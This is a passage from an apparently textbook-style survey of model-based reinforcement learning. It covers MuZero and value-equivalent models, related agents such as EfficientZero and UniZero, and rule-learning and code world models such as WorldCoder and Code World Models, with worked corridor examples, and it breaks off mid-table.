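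The other objection to DIAMOND is that it takes a lot of computation. Lim and colleagues modified it to create JEDI, an agent in which diffusion generates latent states a twelfth the size of the image. JEDI never reconstructs the screen. It learns its latent states by predicting the next one, along with rewards and the end of the game. Its average score was 1.450, practically the same as DIAMOND's 1.459, and it trained in 38 hours instead of 98. The comparison favours JEDI a little, since Lim and colleagues ran it with two settings and reported the better result for each game. In tests on five games, adding reconstruction to JEDI's training made the agent slightly worse.

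This result weakens the main argument for pixels without refuting it. JEDI also learns from every step, so a rich training signal does not require reconstructing the screen. DreamerV3 depends on reconstruction, but only while the model is being trained. Its actor is trained entirely in latent states, so the program never has to draw the imagined screens.

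## MuZero: models that predict only what planning needs

MuZero's model learns to predict only the reward, the value of a position and the probability of each move, because its search uses nothing else. Unlike DreamerV3's model, it isn't trained to reconstruct screens. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues developed MuZero from AlphaZero in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). AlphaZero had reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by searching with the real rules. MuZero keeps AlphaZero's search but replaces the rules with a learned model.

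### Three learned functions

The model consists of three neural networks:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{representation:}\quad & s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t)\\
\text{dynamics:}\quad & r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k)\\
\text{prediction:}\quad & p^k, v^k = f(s^k)
\end{aligned}$$

The superscript counts imagined moves, so *s*⁰ stands for the current position and *s*³ for the position three imagined moves later. The representation network turns recent observations into a latent state. The dynamics network is the forward model, and it is deterministic. The prediction network estimates the value *v* of a latent state and gives a policy *p*, a probability for each move.

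For Atari games, MuZero's latent state is a 6 by 6 grid with 256 numbers in each cell. Training does not tie any of these numbers to an object on the screen.

### One search

Before each real move, MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search in which every node is a latent state. It doesn't play random moves to the end of the game. Each simulation adds one node, and the predicted value of that node stands in for the rest of the game. On the way down the tree, the search always takes the move with the highest

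$$Q(s,a) + P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}\left(c_1 + \ln\frac{N(s)+c_2+1}{c_2}\right)$$

Here Q is the move's average return, P is the probability the prediction network gave it, N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N(s) is the total for all moves from *s*. With the published settings, *c*₁ = 1.25 and *c*₂ = 19,652, the bracket stays close to 1.25 until the search has made thousands of visits. With this formula, the search may never try a move with a low P, whereas UCT tries every move once before comparing them.

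Suppose a half-trained MuZero is at the start of the corridor, with γ = 0.9. The policy prefers the wrong move, with probability 0.6 for left and 0.4 for right. The predicted value is 0.1 after left and 0.5 after right. The dynamics network has already learned that a second move right brings a reward of 1, and the policy favours that move. Four simulations then go as follows:

| Simulation | Score for left | Score for right | Path | Return | Q for left | Q for right |
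|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | left | 0.09 | 0.09 | none yet |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.50 | right | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.80 | right, right | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.96 | right, right, any move | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.75 |

The first simulation starts from a tie, which the example breaks in favour of the more probable move. Its return is the discounted value 0.9 × 0.1. The third simulation finds the win, for a return of 0.9 × 1. (MuZero also rescales Q to lie between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values in the tree. The corridor's values already lie in that range, so the example skips this.)

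The search has now visited right three times and left once. If the agent chooses in proportion to these visits, it moves right with probability 0.75, compared with 0.4 under the policy alone.

### The training loss

Training starts from a recorded position. The representation network encodes the observations up to that point, and the dynamics network then receives the next five actions that the agent really played, but none of the later observations. At each step *k*, the loss compares the three predictions with what happened:

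$$\ell_t = \sum_{k=0}^{5}\Big[\ell^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + \ell^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k)\Big] + c\|\theta\|^2$$

The reward target *u* is the reward the agent received. The value target *z* is the final result in board games. On Atari, it is the discounted sum of the next ten rewards plus the search's value estimate for the position after them. The policy target π is each move's share of the visits in the search. The last term keeps the network's weights θ small.

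If the agent in the example wins in two moves, the value target is 0.9 at the start, 1 after the first move and 0 after the second. The reward targets for the two moves are 0 and 1. The policy target at the start is the search's split of 25% left and 75% right. Training on this target reduces the policy's mistaken preference for left, and the improved policy makes the next search better.

MuZero trains all three networks together, so the representation network learns to store whatever will affect rewards and values a few moves later. Storing the lamp reduced PlaNet's reconstruction loss, but no term in MuZero's loss depends on the lamp, so training doesn't encourage the network to store it.

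### What the designers still supply

MuZero doesn't receive the rules, but it gets more help than an agent in an unfamiliar game could count on.

MuZero receives the list of legal moves in the current position. Deeper in the tree it has no such list, but the policy soon learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in its training games. The search must also know whose turn it is, since a position that is good for one player is bad for the other. This is easy to supply in Go, chess and shogi because the players alternate. MuZero does, however, learn the end of the game. Training treats a finished game as a state that never changes, so the search can run on past a win, as the fourth simulation did.

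The choice of input also reflects knowledge of the rules. The representation network receives the last eight boards in Go and shogi, but the last 100 in chess. Schrittwieser and colleagues chose the longer history so that the model could correctly predict draws, some of which depend on earlier positions, much as the corridor's hidden limit depends on earlier moves. The Atari version receives the last 32 screens and actions. That is enough to count six moves, but someone who didn't know of the limit might have supplied only one screen.

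MuZero's training also takes many games. It learns board games by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did, and keeps the latest million games in memory. AlphaZero trained on 21 million games, which would take a professional 11,500 years at five games a day, according to *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021).

### Results and training budgets

| | Each board game | Each Atari game |
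|---|---|---|
| Simulations per search | 800 | 50 |
| Training updates | 1 million | 1 million |
| Positions per update | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| Processors for training | 16 | 8 |
| Processors for playing | 1,000 | 32 |

MuZero ran on Google's third-generation TPUs, which are chips designed for neural networks. It matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and became slightly stronger at Go, although AlphaZero searched with the exact rules.

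On 57 Atari games, MuZero reached a median human-normalised score of 20.4 and a mean of 50.0, compared with 19.2 and 40.2 for R2D2, the previous best agent, which was model-free. MuZero scored higher than R2D2 in 42 of the games. It used 20 billion frames per game, equivalent to more than ten years of continuous play, while R2D2 used 37.5 billion. A second version, MuZero Reanalyze, repeats the search on old positions with the latest network to produce new training targets without further play. With 200 million frames per game, it reached a median of 7.3, compared with 4.3 for the best model-free agent trained on the same amount of data.

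MuZero scored below the human reference in six games. In Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must survive a series of traps before scoring anything, it scored 0 points, compared with 4,753 for the human. A model that learns only from rewards, values and policies has very little to learn from before the first reward.

### Value equivalence

The theory behind such models came a year later. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, started from the Bellman operator, which calculates the value of a state when the player makes one move with policy π and the function *v* gives the value of whatever follows:

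$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = E_{a\sim\pi,\; s'}\big[r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\big]$$

A model has its own version of this operator, with predicted rewards and next states in place of the real ones. The model is value equivalent to the game, with respect to a set of policies Π and a set of functions V, if

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v = \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and every } v \in V$$

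Value equivalence therefore depends on the choice of policies and functions. A model of the corridor that always predicts a dark lamp is value equivalent if every function in V depends only on the player, the box and the move count. It is no longer value equivalent if V also includes a function that is 1 when the lamp is lit and 0 otherwise, because the true update for a move that doesn't end the game is 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.45 and the model gives 0. As the sets of policies and functions grow, fewer models are value equivalent. Grimm and colleagues proved that only a perfect model is value equivalent for all policies and all functions.

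A model that omits the move limit can assign a high value to a losing move. Suppose the player has made five moves and the box is one push from the target. Moving left now uses the last turn and loses, so its value is 0. In the model, the player can still return to the box and push it onto the target, so moving left is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A planner would still prefer the winning push, worth 1, but only because of the discount. Without discounting, both moves would be worth 1, and the planner might waste its last turn.

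Of these two models, the more accurate one is worse for planning. The first model gets the screen wrong after about half of all moves, but planning with it still produces perfect plans. The second always places the player and the box correctly, and its only error is failing to predict the loss on the sixth move, but a planner using it can lose the game because of that error.

Grimm and colleagues also tested whether value equivalence helps when a model is too small to represent everything. They recorded random play in a grid of four rooms, a ball-catching game and a pole-balancing task, then trained limited models on it. Models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than models trained to predict the next state, especially under the tightest limits. However, they chose the functions in V themselves, some of them from the true values of random policies, whereas an agent in a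 new game has to learn its values and its model at the same time.

### Is such a model enough for planning?

The case for planning with a model like MuZero's rests on three premises:

1. The search chooses moves using only predicted rewards, values and policies.
2. If a model gives the right value for every deterministic policy, the best policy in the model is also the best in the game.
3. Training on rewards, values and policies produces a model that gives those values.

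The first is true by construction. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues proved the second in *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021). They call a model properly value equivalent if policies have the same values in it as in the game. Such a model can differ from the game in other ways. One of their models of the four rooms let the player move diagonally, which the game forbids, but still gave every policy its correct value.

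The third premise is the weak one. The same paper shows that, under a mild assumption about errors in the values, reducing MuZero's loss reduces the model's value error for one policy, the one currently playing. The planning guarantee requires the model's values to be accurate for every deterministic policy, because any policy left out may be the only optimal one.

In an extreme case, an agent in the corridor always moves left and never gets a reward, so a model that predicts zero reward for everything fits its data perfectly and gives the correct value for its policy. A search in that model will never find the win. MuZero would eventually try something else because it adds random noise to its choices during training, but the example shows that a model can fit one policy perfectly and still be badly wrong about another. Grimm and colleagues tried to cover more policies by storing past ones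 and adding a loss for their values, which slightly improved the median Atari score.

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 30 MuZero agents on a pole-balancing task (Cart Pole), 30 on a moon-landing task (Lunar Lander) and 20 on Breakout. They then compared the rewards that each agent's model predicted for a series of actions with the rewards in the real game. Predictions over a few steps were almost exact for the agent's own policy, but the errors grew steadily as the model predicted further ahead, even within the five or ten steps used in training.

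They then checked every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four actions in the other two games. The less likely the agent was to play a sequence, the larger the model's error. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were also inaccurate when evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later. This is a problem for planning, because a search is meant to find better policies than the current one.

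To test the model on its own, He and colleagues gave all moves equal prior probability and replaced the predicted values with random rollouts inside the model. This search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It worked to some extent in Cart Pole, but much less well than the same search with the real simulator. When they restored the learned policy, the search improved on that policy a little in Lunar Lander and Cart Pole, but not in Breakout. Paths chosen with the policy's guidance also had smaller value errors in Cart Pole. The policy evidently keeps the search among moves that the agent often plays, which the model predicts more accurately.

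This test is harsher than normal play, in which MuZero also uses its value network. With that network, searching did much better than sampling from the policy in all three tasks, but some of the gain may come from the value network rather than the forward model.

A value-equivalent model can still support very deep search, at least after enormous amounts of self-play and with a strong policy to guide it. The best evidence comes from Go, where Schrittwieser and colleagues let a trained MuZero search for up to ten seconds a move, about 100 times as long as in training. It played about as well as AlphaZero, which searched with the true rules. On Atari, extra search stopped helping at about 100 simulations, which the researchers suggest was because the models were less accurate. He and colleagues' results give little reason to trust a value-equivalent model without a strong policy to guide the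 search, and an agent in its first hour of a new game doesn't have one.

### How much the search contributes

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, removed MuZero's search from different stages on eight tasks, including Sokoban, Go on a small board, two Atari games and three control tasks. They set the score of an untrained policy to 0% and that of the full agent to 100%:

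| Where the agent used a full tree search | Median strength |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one-step lookahead in training only) | 46.7% |
| To choose moves during training | 66.7% |
| To compute training targets | 68.5% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both of these and in the final test | 100% |

Search helps MuZero mostly during training, when it improves both the targets and the games that the agent learns from. By the end of training, search can add little to what the policy has learned. Using search in the final test made a large difference only in Go and in Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-part pendulum. MuZero is therefore closer to Dreamer than its design suggests, since its model is also useful mainly during training.

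Searching only two moves ahead during training gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that in Ms. Pacman, six simulations per move were enough to learn an effective policy, even though that is too few to try all eight actions.

A better forward model would not have helped much. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced the learned model with the real simulator in the final test, the median gain was about two percentage points. When they replaced MuZero's search with breadth-first search, which tries all moves equally, performance collapsed with both the learned model and the real simulator. Errors in the learned model can't explain the collapse with the simulator. The value network was probably wrong about positions that follow from unlikely moves, so some bad moves looked excellent.

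A version of MuZero trained to reconstruct observations learned a slightly more accurate model, but the overall pattern of results didn't change. Not predicting the screen therefore doesn't, on its own, explain the limits of MuZero's planning in these tasks.

### Learning from less data

MuZero does poorly when limited to two hours of play, as in the Atari 100K test. Ye and colleagues argue that its training targets carry too little information. A reward is a single number, often zero, and the value and policy targets are noisy early in training. Their agent, EfficientZero, adds a target with hundreds of numbers, which is the representation network's encoding of the real next screen. A consistency loss penalises the difference between this encoding and the latent state that the dynamics network predicted.

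This loss has several versions. De Vries and colleagues had tried one in 2021 on two small tasks, with mixed results. The textbook-style survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes it as a squared distance:

$$\big(z_{t+1} - g(z_t, a_t)\big)^2$$

EfficientZero passes the predicted latent state and the encoding of the real screen through another small network, then compares the directions of the outputs instead of measuring the distance between them. It applies the loss over five predicted steps and, like PlaNet's latent overshooting, holds the encoding of the real screen fixed.

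EfficientZero's second change is to predict the total reward over the first few steps instead of a reward for each, because the exact timing of a reward can be hard to predict. In Pong, for example, it is easy to see that a motionless player will miss the ball but hard to say on which frame the point will be lost. The third change is to use the current model to correct value targets from old games, because those targets reflect the play of a weaker policy.

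EfficientZero achieved a mean score of 1.94 and a median of 1.09 on Atari 100K. A deep Q-network used 500 times as much data to achieve a mean of 2.20 and a median of 0.96.

The consistency loss partly departs from MuZero's original idea of predicting only what planning needs. The model now has to predict everything the representation network stores, whether or not it affects the score.

### Chance and memory

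MuZero's dynamics network predicts one next state for each action, so its search can misjudge positions when the next state also depends on chance. Suppose a game tosses a coin after the player's move, shows the result, and gives a reward of 1 for naming the side facing up. The player can always win, so the position before the toss is worth 1. A deterministic model must represent both results with the same latent state. In that state, "heads" and "tails" are each right half the time, so looking past the toss makes the search's estimate worse, lowering it to 1/2.

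Stochastic MuZero splits each step in two. The model first predicts an "afterstate", the position after the player's move but before the chance event. It then predicts probabilities for a set of learned codes that stand for the possible events, and the search can plan a separate reply to each. *Reinforcement Learning* lists 2048 and backgammon as test cases for Stochastic MuZero. It also describes Sampled MuZero, a variant for large or continuous sets of actions.

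*UniZero* (2024) focuses on memory. During training, MuZero encodes only the first position of each sequence and predicts the rest from actions, so it wastes most of the recorded screens. Its latent state also has to hold both the present position and everything worth remembering. The consistency loss makes this harder, because it pulls the predicted state towards the encoding of one screen, which may not show what happened earlier. In Pong, MuZero with a consistency loss learned quickly from four-frame inputs, but with one frame, which doesn't show where the ball is heading, it had not learned the game after 500,000 steps.

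UniZero encodes each observation separately and uses a transformer to predict the next latent state, reward, value and policy from a stretch of recent latent states and actions, so the history no longer has to fit into a single state. UniZero learned Pong from single frames and clearly outperformed other agents on VisualMatch, which tests whether an agent can remember something it saw much earlier. In principle, it could count moves in the corridor from single screens, but it would still forget a key picked up before the stretch it keeps.

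Researchers have continued to change what the latent state contains. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) introduces COMET, which divides the state into slots for separate objects and searches over them. MuZero's complexity has so far prevented a formal analysis, according to *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026), which studies the same style of training in linear systems with Gaussian noise, a much simpler setting than any of these games.

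### Models and opponents

In two-player games, a model's accuracy can also depend on the opponent's policy. MuZero's search tree includes the opponent's moves, so the dynamics network doesn't need to predict them. But MuZero learns its values and policy from self-play, and an opponent with a different style can steer the game into positions that self-play rarely reached, where the model may be less accurate.

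*Co-Learning Empirical Games & World Models* (Smith and Wellman, 2024) tests how much the choice of training opponents matters. In its game, Harvest, two players pick apples in an orchard where apples grow back faster if other apples are nearby. Smith and Wellman trained seven world models on a million transitions each, using a different combination of three strategies (random play and two learned ones) for each model. They tested each model on 16 pairings, some including a fourth strategy that none of the models had trained on. When predicting observations, models trained on one strategy had an average loss of 3.6 to 5.3, compared with 1.45 for the model trained on all three.

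The model trained on the two learned strategies predicted 83% of observations correctly. Adding random play made its training data more varied and lowered the loss, but accuracy fell to 68%. Smith and Wellman think the random player filled the data with situations that don't occur in sensible play.

The Dyna-PSRO algorithm collects varied opponents as it learns. It builds on Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO), which keeps a growing set of strategies and repeatedly trains a new one to do well against a mixture of the existing ones. Dyna-PSRO uses the games between these strategies to train a world model, then trains each new strategy partly inside that model. In several games with hidden information, it found strategies with lower regret than PSRO did, meaning that players had less to gain by switching strategies, and it needed far less real play to find them. Unlike MuZero's model, Dyna-PSRO's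 predicts observations, so these experiments don't show how much a value-equivalent model would gain from the same variety of opponents.

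## Rules and programs as forward models

None of the 9,216 numbers in MuZero's latent state for an Atari game stands for a rule that a person could read. A forward model can also consist of explicit rules. For the corridor, with cells numbered from 1 to 6, twelve lines of Python are enough (given Python's `random` module):

```python
def step(player, box, moves, action):
    d = 1 if action == "right" else -1
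    ahead = player + d
    if ahead == box and 1 < box + d < 6:
        player, box = ahead, box + d
    elif ahead != box and 1 < ahead < 6:
        player = ahead
    moves = moves + 1
    won = box == 5
    lost = moves == 6 and not won
    lamp = random.choice(["lit", "dark"])
    return player, box, moves, lamp, int(won), won or lost
```

Anyone who reads Python can check this model line by line. If it makes a wrong prediction, a programmer can find the faulty line and change only that line, whereas retraining a network to correct one prediction may make its other predictions worse. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models for language-model agents, points out that people can inspect, replay and verify such a program independently of the language model that wrote it.

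Explicit rules may also need very little data. A learner that prefers short programs could write the push rule after seeing one push, and the rule would apply to every box in every corridor. But someone has to choose the language for the rules. A learner could express a move limit in Python, but not in a language with no way to count moves, however many games it watches.

A program can also fit every observed game and still be wrong. Suppose a learner watches five games in which the player chooses each move by flipping a coin. On average, the five games last about 21 moves in total, and fewer than two of them end in a loss. About 14% of such samples contain no loss, so a program without the `lost` line would fit them. The words `and not won` matter only when the player wins on the sixth move, and two samples in three contain no such game. If the limit were 20 moves, fewer than 2% of random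 games would end in a loss.

The condition `1 < box + d < 6` stops the box at a wall, which never happens in this corridor. A program without that condition models this level perfectly but could fail on a level with the target in a different place.

### Board games from observed moves

Programs learned the rules of games by watching them played well before language models could write code. *Learning Rules of Simplified Boardgames by Observing* (Björnsson, 2012) describes a learner for a narrow class of board games. In these games, two players alternate, moving one piece per turn. A piece captures any piece on its destination square, and a player wins by getting certain pieces to certain squares. The learner mainly has to work out how each type of piece moves.

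The learner records a move as a chain of steps, each with a direction and whether the square is empty, holds the player's own piece or holds an opponent's piece. For each type of piece, it builds a finite automaton, a diagram of states joined by arrows in which every path to an accepting state describes a legal move. The first automaton accepts only the observed moves. The learner then merges pairs of states wherever the result still fits the data, and keeps the smallest automaton it finds. Merging can turn a chain of forward steps into a loop meaning "any number of empty squares, then perhaps a capture", which covers slides that were not in the data.

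Björnsson tested this on random play in three games, including one with chess pieces. When the records listed every legal move in each position, 50 games always produced the best possible automata. When they listed only the move played, the learner needed more games to see enough variety. On average, it needed about two games for a chess pawn, 13 for a knight and nearly 150 for a queen. Even 1,000 games were too few for checkers pieces, which can make several jumps in one move.

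In random play, a queen or bishop rarely captures from one corner of the board to the opposite corner, and some sets of 1,000 games had no example. The learner could still handle this capture because the games included the same kind of capture one square shorter. It could also infer the maximum length of a game from any tied game, but only because Björnsson's definition of a game included such a limit.

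### Rules without ready-made concepts

In *Inductive general game playing*, Cropper, Evans and Law (2019) took 50 games from the General Game Playing competition and reversed the task, so that a program had to learn each game's rules from records of play. These rules determined the next state, the legal moves, when the game ended and the scores.

ILASP, the best of the four rule-learning systems tested, reached 86% accuracy when true and false cases were weighted equally, but it solved only 40% of the tasks perfectly. A rule that is right most of the time may still allow an illegal move or miss a win.

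Learning the rules was difficult partly because the learners started with only basic facts, such as what each cell contains. To recognise a win in Connect Four, a learner has to invent the concept of a line, which requires rows, columns and diagonals. The reference rules for scoring that game use 72 conditions, but would need more than 400 without such helper concepts. Researchers had often avoided this problem by supplying the concepts, such as "same row" for Sudoku.

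An earlier system, described in *Learning Games from Videos Guided by Descriptive Complexity*, needed only a few filmed demonstrations and little background knowledge. According to Cropper and colleagues, it learned the legal moves and winning conditions but not how a move changes the board.

### Cause and effect in Breakout

*Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) learned rules for Breakout, a game where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to hit bricks. Each rule, or schema, lists conditions on an object, its neighbours and sometimes the player's action. If all the conditions hold, the schema predicts a reward or an attribute at the next step, such as the ball's new position. Several schemas can predict the same effect, and any one of them is enough. If none predicts a movement, the model predicts that the object will stay where it is.

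The learner adds schemas one at a time. Each schema must make no false predictions on the recorded data and explain as many of the remaining cases as possible. Because the model lists the possible causes of each effect, a planner can work backwards from a reward to the actions that would produce it.

After training on ordinary Breakout, the agent played altered versions without further learning. Kansky and colleagues compared it with A3C, a model-free agent that received equivalent information about the objects:

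| Version | Schema Networks | A3C |
|---|---|---|
| Paddle moved up | 41.4 | 11.1 |
| Wall in the middle | 35.2 | 8.0 |
| Target that reappears elsewhere | 21.4 | 6.9 |
| Juggling three balls | −0.1 | −17.5 |

These are new layouts under known rules, which should favour any agent that plans with an accurate model. A3C doesn't plan, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of explicit rules from that of planning. Kansky and colleagues also supplied the objects, including labels for individual parts of the paddle. Their learner requires consistent data, so it could not handle the corridor's lamp.

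### EMPA and human players

In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) present EMPA, the Exploring, Modeling and Planning Agent, which learns the rules of whole video games. They restricted its models to part of the Video Game Description Language, the language of the GVGAI games. A model specifies how each type of object moves, such as in a straight line, at random or towards another object. For each pair of types, it specifies what happens when two objects touch, such as one pushing, destroying or picking up the other. It also defines how the player wins and loses.

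With ten types of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10^37 possible models. EMPA compares them by Bayesian inference:

$$p(\theta \mid s, a) \propto p(s \mid \theta, a)\,p(\theta)$$

Here θ is a model, *s* the observed states and *a* the actions. All models start out equally probable, so EMPA favours the one that makes the observations most likely. Suppose an object moves one cell to the right three times in a row. A model in which it always moves right gives this a probability of 1. A model in which it is equally likely to stay put or move in any of four directions gives a probability of (1/5)³, or 1/125. After these three observations, the first model is therefore 125 times as probable as the second.

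EMPA uses the most probable model as a simulator to plan how to win and how to bring about contact between objects that it hasn't yet seen touch.

Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, made up of 27 basic games and variants of them. Each person played six games, and 20 people played each game. The participants knew which keys they could press but not the rules. Every object was a plain coloured block, so nobody could recognise a key or a door by its appearance. The researchers measured learning efficiency as

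$$\kappa = \frac{\text{levels won}}{\text{levels in the game}} \times \frac{\text{levels won}}{\text{steps taken}}$$

EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's in 79 of the 90 games, and it was more efficient than people in roughly two-thirds of them. Double DQN, a version of the deep Q-network, was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient in 22. In Bait, where the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key, EMPA won all five levels in under 1,000 steps. Double DQN took 250,000 steps to win two levels and failed to win the rest within a million steps.

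EMPA had large advantages over the network, because it received a list of objects and their positions and its rule language closely matched the games. Tsividis and colleagues say it remains open whether the approach would work as well in games that the language matches less closely. In the corridor, EMPA could learn to push the box but could not learn the move limit, because it considers only endings in which the number of objects of some type falls to zero.

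### Language models as programmers

Python can express far more rules than EMPA's language, but there are too many possible Python programs to search blindly. A language model can narrow the search because its training data contains a lot of code and many descriptions of games.

In *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, Tang, Key and Ellis (2024) used GPT-4 to write one function that predicts the next state and another that predicts the reward. An ordinary planner then chooses the moves. WorldCoder calls the language model only to write or repair the program, which costs less than calling it for every move.

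WorldCoder's program must reproduce every transition and reward observed so far. It must also be optimistic, meaning that some sequence of actions in the model leads from the start to a positive reward. Suppose the agent has to open a door with a key it has never found. WorldCoder may write a program in which touching the key brings a reward. This could be false, but acting on it gets the agent closer to the door and produces data for correcting the program.

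If a program fails, GPT-4 receives it together with some of the failed examples and writes a new version. Successive repairs form a tree, and WorldCoder has to decide which program to repair next. For each one, it represents the chance of a successful repair by a probability distribution that starts as

$$\mathrm{Beta}\big(1 + 5h,\; 1 + 5(1-h)\big)$$

where *h* is the share of observations that the program explains. Each failed repair adds 1 to the second number. WorldCoder draws a value from every program's distribution and repairs the program with the highest draw, a method called Thompson sampling. A program that explains 60% of the observations starts with a mean of 4/7, or 0.57, and one that explains 50% starts with 0.50. After two failed repairs, the first program's mean drops to 4/9, or 0.44, and the second becomes the more likely choice.

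Deep reinforcement learning took more than a million steps to learn Sokoban with two boxes, while WorldCoder by default starts writing its model after ten actions. Some of this speed probably comes from information about Sokoban, a well-known puzzle, in GPT-4's training data. That information wasn't enough on its own, since an agent that used a language model to choose moves directly couldn't play well. Tang and colleagues assumed deterministic, fully observed games and gave WorldCoder the objects.

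Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*, developed the same idea independently. They tested it on 18 environments, including simulated robots. For most of them, the language model received a written description and ten recorded episodes, half from random play and half from somewhat better play. The search for a good program was itself a Monte Carlo tree search, with three actions: generate new code, improve a wrong prediction or fix a crash. It scored each program by

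$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{3}\Big(\mathbf{1}[\hat{s}'_i = s'_i] + \mathbf{1}[\hat{r}_i = r_i] + \mathbf{1}[\hat{d}_i = d_i]\Big)$$

Each transition is worth one point, split equally between predicting the next state, the reward and whether the episode ends. Leaving out the lamp, a corridor program with no move limit would score about 97% on random play, because it misses only a third of a point each time a game ends in a loss.

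These programs ran between 10,000 and a million times faster than asking a language model to predict each outcome, which makes a long search practical. Like WorldCoder, the method assumed deterministic, fully observed environments.

### Many small programs for noisy games

Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, replaced the single program with hundreds of small ones, called experts. One might state that the player dies on touching a skull, and another that pressing left on a platform gives the player a speed of −2. The model multiplies their predictions:

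$$p(o_{t+1} \mid o_{1:t}, a_{1:t}) \propto \prod_i p_i(o_{t+1} \mid o_{1:t}, a_{1:t})^{\theta_i}$$

Here *o* is an observation, *a* an action, and θᵢ the weight of expert *i*. An expert that makes no prediction about an attribute gives every value the same probability, so it doesn't affect the prediction for that attribute. Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded play as probable as possible, then removes experts with very low weights.

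Two experts could represent the corridor's lamp, one giving "lit" a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. With equal weights, their product is the same for "lit" and "dark", so the model gives each a probability of 0.5. If the lamp were lit three times out of four, training could raise the first expert's weight until it was 0.5 above the second's, which would make the odds of "lit" 9^0.5, or 3 to 1.

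PoE-World learned from a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames for each of two Atari games, then refined its model during at most 3,000 steps of play. In Pong, it lost on average by 12.3 points, while WorldCoder, given the same demonstration, lost by 17 and random play lost by 20.7. PPO, a model-free algorithm, lost by 21 after 100,000 steps but won by 17 after 20 million. In Montezuma's Revenge, PoE-World scored 100 points by collecting the first key. All the other agents scored 0, including PPO after 20 million steps.

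Collecting the key is impressive because the demonstration never earned a reward, but it is only a small part of the game. PoE-World also relies on a program that detects objects on the screen. Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to correct that program by hand for each game, so they could not test the full Atari collection.

### From rule text to a playable program

*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) extends code world models to two-player games, including games with dice and hidden cards. The agent receives the rules in English and five complete games played with random moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro then writes a program that lists the legal moves, updates the state, and computes what each player sees, the rewards, the odds of chance events and whether the game has ended.

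The agent turns the recorded games into unit tests. Some tests start the program from a recorded position, apply the recorded move and compare the result with the recorded outcome. Others check rewards, observations and legal moves. When a test fails, Gemini receives the program and the error report and writes a repair. The agent chooses which version to repair by Thompson sampling, as WorldCoder does, and stops when every test passes or after 500 calls.

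Lehrach and colleagues tested the programs on 10,000 transitions from other games, some with skilled players, to check that they did not just fit the five games. Of the five programs for games without hidden information, the backgammon program was 99.93% accurate and the other four made no errors. Those four included programs for new versions of tic-tac-toe and chess, which the researchers invented so that Gemini could not have seen them in training.

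The agent then played with Monte Carlo tree search, running 1,000 simulations per move. Its opponents were the same search with the true rules and Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly. The table gives wins, losses and draws over 200 games, half of them as first player:

| Game | Calls to write the program | Against true-rules search | Against Gemini | Wins by Gemini's forfeit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
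| Tic-tac-toe | 2.0 | 0, 0, 200 | 5, 0, 195 | 0 |
| Connect Four | 2.0 | 97, 103, 0 | 200, 0, 0 | 3 |
| New tic-tac-toe | 2.4 | 125, 75, 0 | 182, 17, 1 | 0 |
| New chess | 5.2 | 67, 60, 73 | 200, 0, 0 | 189 |
| Backgammon | 16.8 | 15, 185, 0 | 200, 0, 0 | 200 |

Lehrach and colleagues conclude that neither the agent using the learned rules nor the one using the true rules clearly won in any of these games. That is fair for four of them, but in backgammon the agent using the learned rules lost more than 90% of its games, even though its program was nearly perfect.

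In the games against Gemini, players received no list of legal moves and forfeited if they made an illegal one. All of the agent's backgammon wins and almost all of its wins at the new chess came from forfeits, so they show that the program kept track of the rules, not that the agent had a better strategy. The results in Connect Four and the new tic-tac-toe are better evidence of stronger play.

The researchers also trained policies inside the programs, much as Dreamer trains inside its neural model. These policies nearly always did worse than search in games without hidden information, but they beat search in two of the four hidden-information games tested.

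### Hidden cards

A player who cannot see the opponent's cards doesn't know which state to search from. Lehrach and colleagues used a version of tree search that starts each simulation from a possible hidden state and combines statistics from positions that look the same to the player. Suppose a deck contains only a jack, a queen and a king, and the player holds the king. Some simulations give the opponent the jack and others the queen, but the player must choose the same move in both cases.

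Gemini writes a second program to supply these states. The program generates a complete history of the game, including the deal and the opponent's moves. The agent replays this history in the forward model and checks that it reproduces everything the player saw and did. A history that passes this check is possible, but the program may still sample possible histories with the wrong probabilities.

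In the easier setting, called open deck, the five training games reveal all the hidden cards afterwards. The results on test games were:

| Game | Calls | Correct transition tests | Consistent histories |
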